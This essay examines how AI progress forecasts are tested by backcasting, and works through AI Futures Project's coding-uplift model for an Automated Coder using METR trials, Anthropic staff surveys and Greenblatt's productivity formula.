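Passing a backcast is much weaker evidence than failing one. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data. The first is superexponential, with an anchor of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an 8.4% reduction at each doubling. The second adds a squared term to steady growth:

log₂(horizon in minutes) = log₂ 9.5 + 2.17 × t + 0.1 × t²

Here t is the number of years since the start in early 2025. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and both fit the past better than the curves in the AI 2027 model did.

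| Years from the start | Superexponential curve | Curve with a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| −1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| +1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| +3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| +4 | 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
| +4.6 | infinite | 4 working months |

Over the five years before the start, the curves never differ by more than about 15%. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference, so either curve would look good in a backward test. Three years after the start, the curves differ 25-fold, and before 2030 one reaches infinity while the other gives a few months.

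A good backcast therefore counts in a model's favour only if competing models would have failed the same test. Models with more adjustable parameters are less likely to fail it. METR's record had 11 data points at the time, and titotal counts six parameters in a simplified version of the AI 2027 horizon model and nine in the full one. The critique ends with six different stories that all "fit the data" if the forecaster can give reasons for ignoring some of the points. In one, growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours. Depending on the story, the superhuman coder arrives within a year, in ten years or never. AI Futures Project agrees with this part of the critique.

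In the table, either curve gives nearly the same horizon for 2020, so someone estimating a starting value doesn't need to know which is right.

### When the test is circular

A backcast tests a model only if someone obtained the past values independently of the model's assumptions. In the audit example, the analyst started from a 4-hour anchor and used METR's 131-day doubling time to estimate a horizon of 44 seconds three years earlier. Suppose the analyst publishes the 44 seconds in a table of historical horizons. Later, a forecaster builds a model with the same anchor and doubling time, runs it backward and gets 44 seconds. The two figures would match even if the true value had been 10 minutes. Fitting a curve through the two points would also only recover the 131-day doubling time that the analyst had assumed.

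Dependence is usually partial and harder to notice. After fixing the research speed-up, AI Futures Project compared the new backcast with the average of six people's estimates of how much earlier models had accelerated research. The six included Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the two members of the group who had answered titotal's critique. All six made their estimates before seeing the backcast, and the curve fell within the range of uncertainty. But AI Futures Project acknowledges that it has no ground truth for this quantity. Because the estimators included the model's creators, the agreement shows that the model now matches their beliefs. It doesn't show whether AI tools sped up research by that much.

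The same difficulty affects forecasts based on very long economic records. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a growth model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, it gives infinite output around the middle of this century. Nobody recorded output in prehistory, so the early figures combine rough population estimates with assumptions about income per person. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that such data are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or moved through a few distinct periods. Where historians filled gaps in the data by assuming steady growth, a good fit shows only that the model matches their assumption.

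One remedy economists use is to find another direct measurement. The Maddison Project, which compiles historical incomes for many countries, inherited a method that compared countries' incomes in 1990 and projected them backward using each country's growth rate. This is the same as extrapolating from a single anchor. In a 2018 revision, the project added direct income comparisons for other years, which let it check the projected levels.

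If no second measurement exists, a forecaster can at least repeat the test without the filled-in values, much as METR did with the zeros it had assumed for GPT-2. If the model no longer fits well, the original fit was not evidence for it.

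## A full example, the speed-up AI gives programmers

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now bases its forecasts mainly on coding uplift. It is trying to predict when a leading AI company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It used to rely on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simpler method with three inputs. The method uses the formula for a quantity with a floor, so only the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially.

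Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gives median values of 2x for uplift in August 2026, 5 months for the doubling time, and 20x for the uplift at which AI has automated coding. All three are judgements based on indirect evidence.

### The evidence for 2x

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value. It comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. AI shortened tasks by 18% (an uplift of about 1.2x) for the 10 developers who had taken part in an earlier trial, and by 4% (about 1.04x) for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals for both results include no effect.

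METR believes these figures are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This supports METR's view, but a re-analysis can't recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

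The experiment is also too old to give a lower limit for August 2026. If uplift was 1.04 in November 2025 and the part above 1 doubled every 5 months, uplift would have reached 1.14 by August. If it was 1.2 in November, it would have reached 1.7.

The estimate at the other end comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, in which the geometric mean was 4x. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, partly because Anthropic didn't explain what it meant by productivity. Staff might have estimated how much longer their current work would take without AI. Greenblatt is more interested in how much faster employees would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally productive. By that definition, he guessed in April that the speed-up was 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering. Kokotajlo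 cites a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for research labour as a whole and presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

The two definitions differ because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), so by that measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast, even if the website is barely useful. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median speed-up was 3x, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. Epoch AI estimates how long engineers would need to reproduce AI-assisted code, but it treats the time saved as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less,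 or built something else.

An anchor of 2x is therefore a reasonable compromise, but the sources on either side of it measure different things.

### The doubling time and the correction for Mythos

The growth rate comes from two Anthropic surveys. In September 2025, the median answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a 1.25x speed-up. The result for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was 4x. The part above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, a 12-fold increase. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one doubling about every 2 months.

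AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group uses the surveys to estimate how uplift rises with general capability. It then estimates when a model on the trend would have been as capable as Mythos Preview, and uses that date instead of the actual release date. At 3.5 months per doubling, 3.6 doublings take about 12.5 months, which puts the adjusted date around October 2026, half a year after the model came out.

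The correction makes sense if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, since a forecaster shouldn't assume similar jumps will keep happening. But it is a mistake if the model was an early sign of lasting acceleration.

The two surveys also differ in whom they asked and how they averaged the answers. The first result is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The second is the geometric mean from what METR describes as a 130-person poll on Slack. Heavy users probably report larger gains than other staff, which would make the measured growth too slow. Using a geometric mean instead of a median could have the opposite effect if a few people gave very high answers.

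Kokotajlo expects staff to overestimate their uplift, but argues that this doesn't affect the growth rate much unless the bias has increased over time. That is true if staff always exaggerate the part of the uplift above 1 by the same factor. For example, if both 0.25 and 3 are twice the true values, the increase is still 12-fold.

Other kinds of constant bias don't cancel, and they can make the estimated growth rate wrong. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by about 40 percentage points. An uplift of 1.25 means that tasks take 80% as long as they would without AI, and an uplift of 4 means they take 25% as long. To correct for an error of that size, we add 40 points to each, which gives 120% and 65%, or uplifts of 0.83 and 1.54. The first is a slowdown, so the two results no longer have a doubling time. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's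 staff make this kind of error.

Kokotajlo's own median is 5 months rather than 3.5, partly because he defers to Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland, who both think growth is slower. The model's rate therefore combines staff perceptions at one company with the impressions of two researchers.

### Running the model forward

To get from 2x to 20x, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the speed-up reaches 20x around May 2028. In the table, the doubling time stays at 5 months and the anchor, the uplift in August 2026, varies.

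| Anchor | Where it comes from | Months until 20x | Uplift 15 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's new developers | 44 | 1.005x |
| 1.2x | METR's returning developers | 33 | 1.03x |
| 1.7x | Greenblatt, all research labour | 24 | 1.09x |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 1.13x |
| 4x | Anthropic's April survey | 13 | 1.38x |

The choice of anchor moves the forecast by up to two and a half years, while raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds only about three and a half months. The group's full model puts the threshold at 32x in the median case, but Kokotajlo lowers it to 20x because that model doesn't account for AIs doing some coding tasks less efficiently than humans.

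A reader objected that no speed-up of human programmers shows that AI can work without them. In the comments, an author from AI Futures Project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so the speed-up is a valid sign of how close AI is to doing all of it. This is plausible for most of the work, but a few tasks that only humans can do could keep programmers employed well past a 20x speed-up.

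The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more tasks, and it includes changes in the growth of computing power. A reader quoted its results for Kokotajlo's uplift method from the group's website as a median of October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The simple formula gives a date about seven months later than that median.

METR's survey suggests much slower growth ahead. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The part above 1 doubled about every 7 months in the first year, but the forecast implies a doubling time of about 20 months in the second. At that pace, uplift wouldn't reach 20x until 2033. The respondents weren't a sample of AI company staff, and METR asked about the value of their work rather than coding speed. Even so, they didn't expect the exponential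 growth that the model assumes.

### Running it back to spring 2025

May 2025 is fifteen months, or three doubling times, before August 2026, so Kokotajlo's values give a starting uplift of 1 + 1 ÷ 8, or about 1.13x. At that uplift, programmers finish a task in about 11% less time than without AI.

METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, covers the same period. METR randomly allowed or banned AI on tasks that 16 experienced developers chose from their own open-source projects. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is the main result and the one Willison quotes. That is an uplift of 0.84, and METR's confidence interval converts to a range of 0.72 to 0.98.

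No anchor or doubling time in the table's range can reproduce this result. The part above 1 would have to be −0.16 to give 0.84, but halving a positive number never makes it negative. In the formula, less capable AI helps less, down to a limit of no help at all. Including a slowdown would require another term, perhaps for the time developers spend checking what the AI wrote.

Developers may keep using tools that slow them down because they don't notice the slowdown. Those in the trial believed that AI had made them about 32% faster when they were actually working more slowly. This also casts doubt on the 1.3x speed-up that METR's later survey respondents recalled for March 2025, which closely matches what the trial's developers believed.

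The trial doesn't prove the model wrong, because its setting was very different from an AI company. The developers knew their projects well, and their experience with AI tools varied. The model is about engineers at leading AI companies, who can use new AI models before the public can and may be much more practised with them. But familiarity with the code may not explain the whole difference. The new developers in METR's second experiment came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, and gained less than the returning developers. This is only weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap.

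So 1.13x could be right for AI companies, but the trial provides no evidence for it, because the starting value comes entirely from the assumed doubling time.

### An early value that decides the rate

Like the 44-second estimate for audits, the 1.13x figure can't be evidence for the growth rate used to calculate it. An independent measurement from spring 2025 would be very informative, because small differences in the early value imply very different growth rates. The table assumes an uplift of 2x in August 2026.

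| Uplift in May 2025 | Implied doubling time | Months from August 2026 until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30x | 8.6 months | 37 |
| 1.13x | 5.0 months | 21 |
| 1.05x | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 1.01x | 2.3 months | 10 |
| 0.84x | none | no answer |

The confidence interval in METR's first trial is 0.26 wide, about the same as the gap between 1.05x and 1.30x. An equally precise trial inside an AI company therefore couldn't have distinguished a 15-month forecast from a 37-month one.

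This qualifies the argument in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that even rough uplift estimates can give a narrower range than time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's horizon model, changing one parameter, which controls how quickly growth accelerates, can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range in the table is much narrower, but only because it assumes exponential growth at a constant rate. The slower growth that METR's respondents expect would widen the range by several years.

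### The lowered estimate for early 2025

AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimate of past uplift. *AI 2027* described a 1.9x speed-up in AI software research by the end of 2026. This measure covers more than coding, and it is usually smaller than coding uplift because research also has to wait for experiments to run. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, it found uplift behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

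Measured against the scenario, almost a year of growth had produced no progress. This can happen even when growth is as fast as predicted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario started with an uplift of 1.2 in April 2025 and that the part above 1 doubled every 5 months. The forecasters later decide that the true value in April was 1.05, but keep the same growth rate. By December, uplift is about 1.15, which is still below the scenario's starting point, so progress measured against the scenario is negative.

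The group acknowledges that the change puts reality behind the scenario. In the example, the part of the speed-up above 1 is a quarter of what the scenario assumed, so reality is two doublings, or 10 months, behind. The delay stays at 10 months as long as the growth rates match. A forecaster who treats it as a slower pace and stretches the remaining timeline in proportion will predict too long a delay. In August the group wrote that the revision makes "pace" a less natural way to describe uplift. It estimated overall progress, across several measures, at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in its first grading.

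The group had changed its forecasts before because of assumptions about uplift. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model did, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups to AI research before full automation.

### Combining uplift, revenue and horizons

The group's overall forecast combines three methods, based on uplift, the revenue of the leading AI company, and METR's time horizons. Each author chooses the weights, and uplift gets the most. According to the reader who quoted the website, uplift has 49.9% of the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast.

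The group prefers uplift because the level needed for an Automated Coder is clearer and because uplift minus 1 seems to grow more steadily with capability than time horizons do. However, the group considers horizons easier to measure. Revenue is also well recorded, but it is less closely tied to coding. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group has to guess how much a company would earn once it had automated coding. Several readers distrusted the revenue method most, because a company can sell more without getting much closer to AI that works without programmers.

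Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He says he guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce. But the authors say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

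The three methods also share most of their calculation. Each one estimates only how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder requires. The same model then predicts when a company will reach that amount. If the model's growth rate for computing power is too high, all three dates will be too early, and they will still agree. Some of the data also come from the same company, since the uplift method uses Anthropic's staff surveys and the revenue method uses its sales.

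The agreement is therefore some evidence against a large mistake in any one threshold, but weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would give. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence seems about right. The evidence would be stronger if three people each set the inputs for one method without knowing the others' results.

### Uplift evidence since August 2026

The most important new evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the source of the 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark progress. The Indian Express reports that, in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

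From April's 4x to this 12x, the part of the speed-up above 1 rose from 3 to 11 in about six months. It doubled every 3.2 months, faster than Kokotajlo's 5 and close to the group's corrected 3.5. However, the 12x can't be on the same scale as his 20x threshold. If it were, an Automated Coder would be only four months away at 5 months per doubling, but METR found that human researchers still control the work. The 4x has the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, describes it as likely overstated.

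The benchmark result is more useful because it doesn't depend on what staff believe. It also weakens the correction for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as the old trend, the corrected doubling time of 3.5 months falls to about 1.8 months, slightly below the uncorrected figure.

Greenblatt's post includes a formula that relates faster progress to faster staff. He assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs:

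speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

His private estimate of 1.7x gives a speed-up in progress of 1.23x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x he had expected for this year, according to thezvi. To get METR's 1.9x, staff would have to work about 4.7 times as fast, or 2.6 times if AI caused only half of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's curve gives 2.3x for October, so his anchor may have been too low. But the formula can't determine the right value. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the 4.7 becomes 17 with an exponent of 0.3 and 3.4 with an exponent of 0.7.

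Other recent figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much time it saves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's merged code, and reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. Neither number can be converted directly into uplift, because people may spend much of the time they save on directing and checking the agents. More code also doesn't always lead to more useful software. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that found more new applications on software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use.

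ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. To improve on Kokotajlo's inputs, the analysis would need to define uplift precisely and include results from the same question asked at two or more dates.
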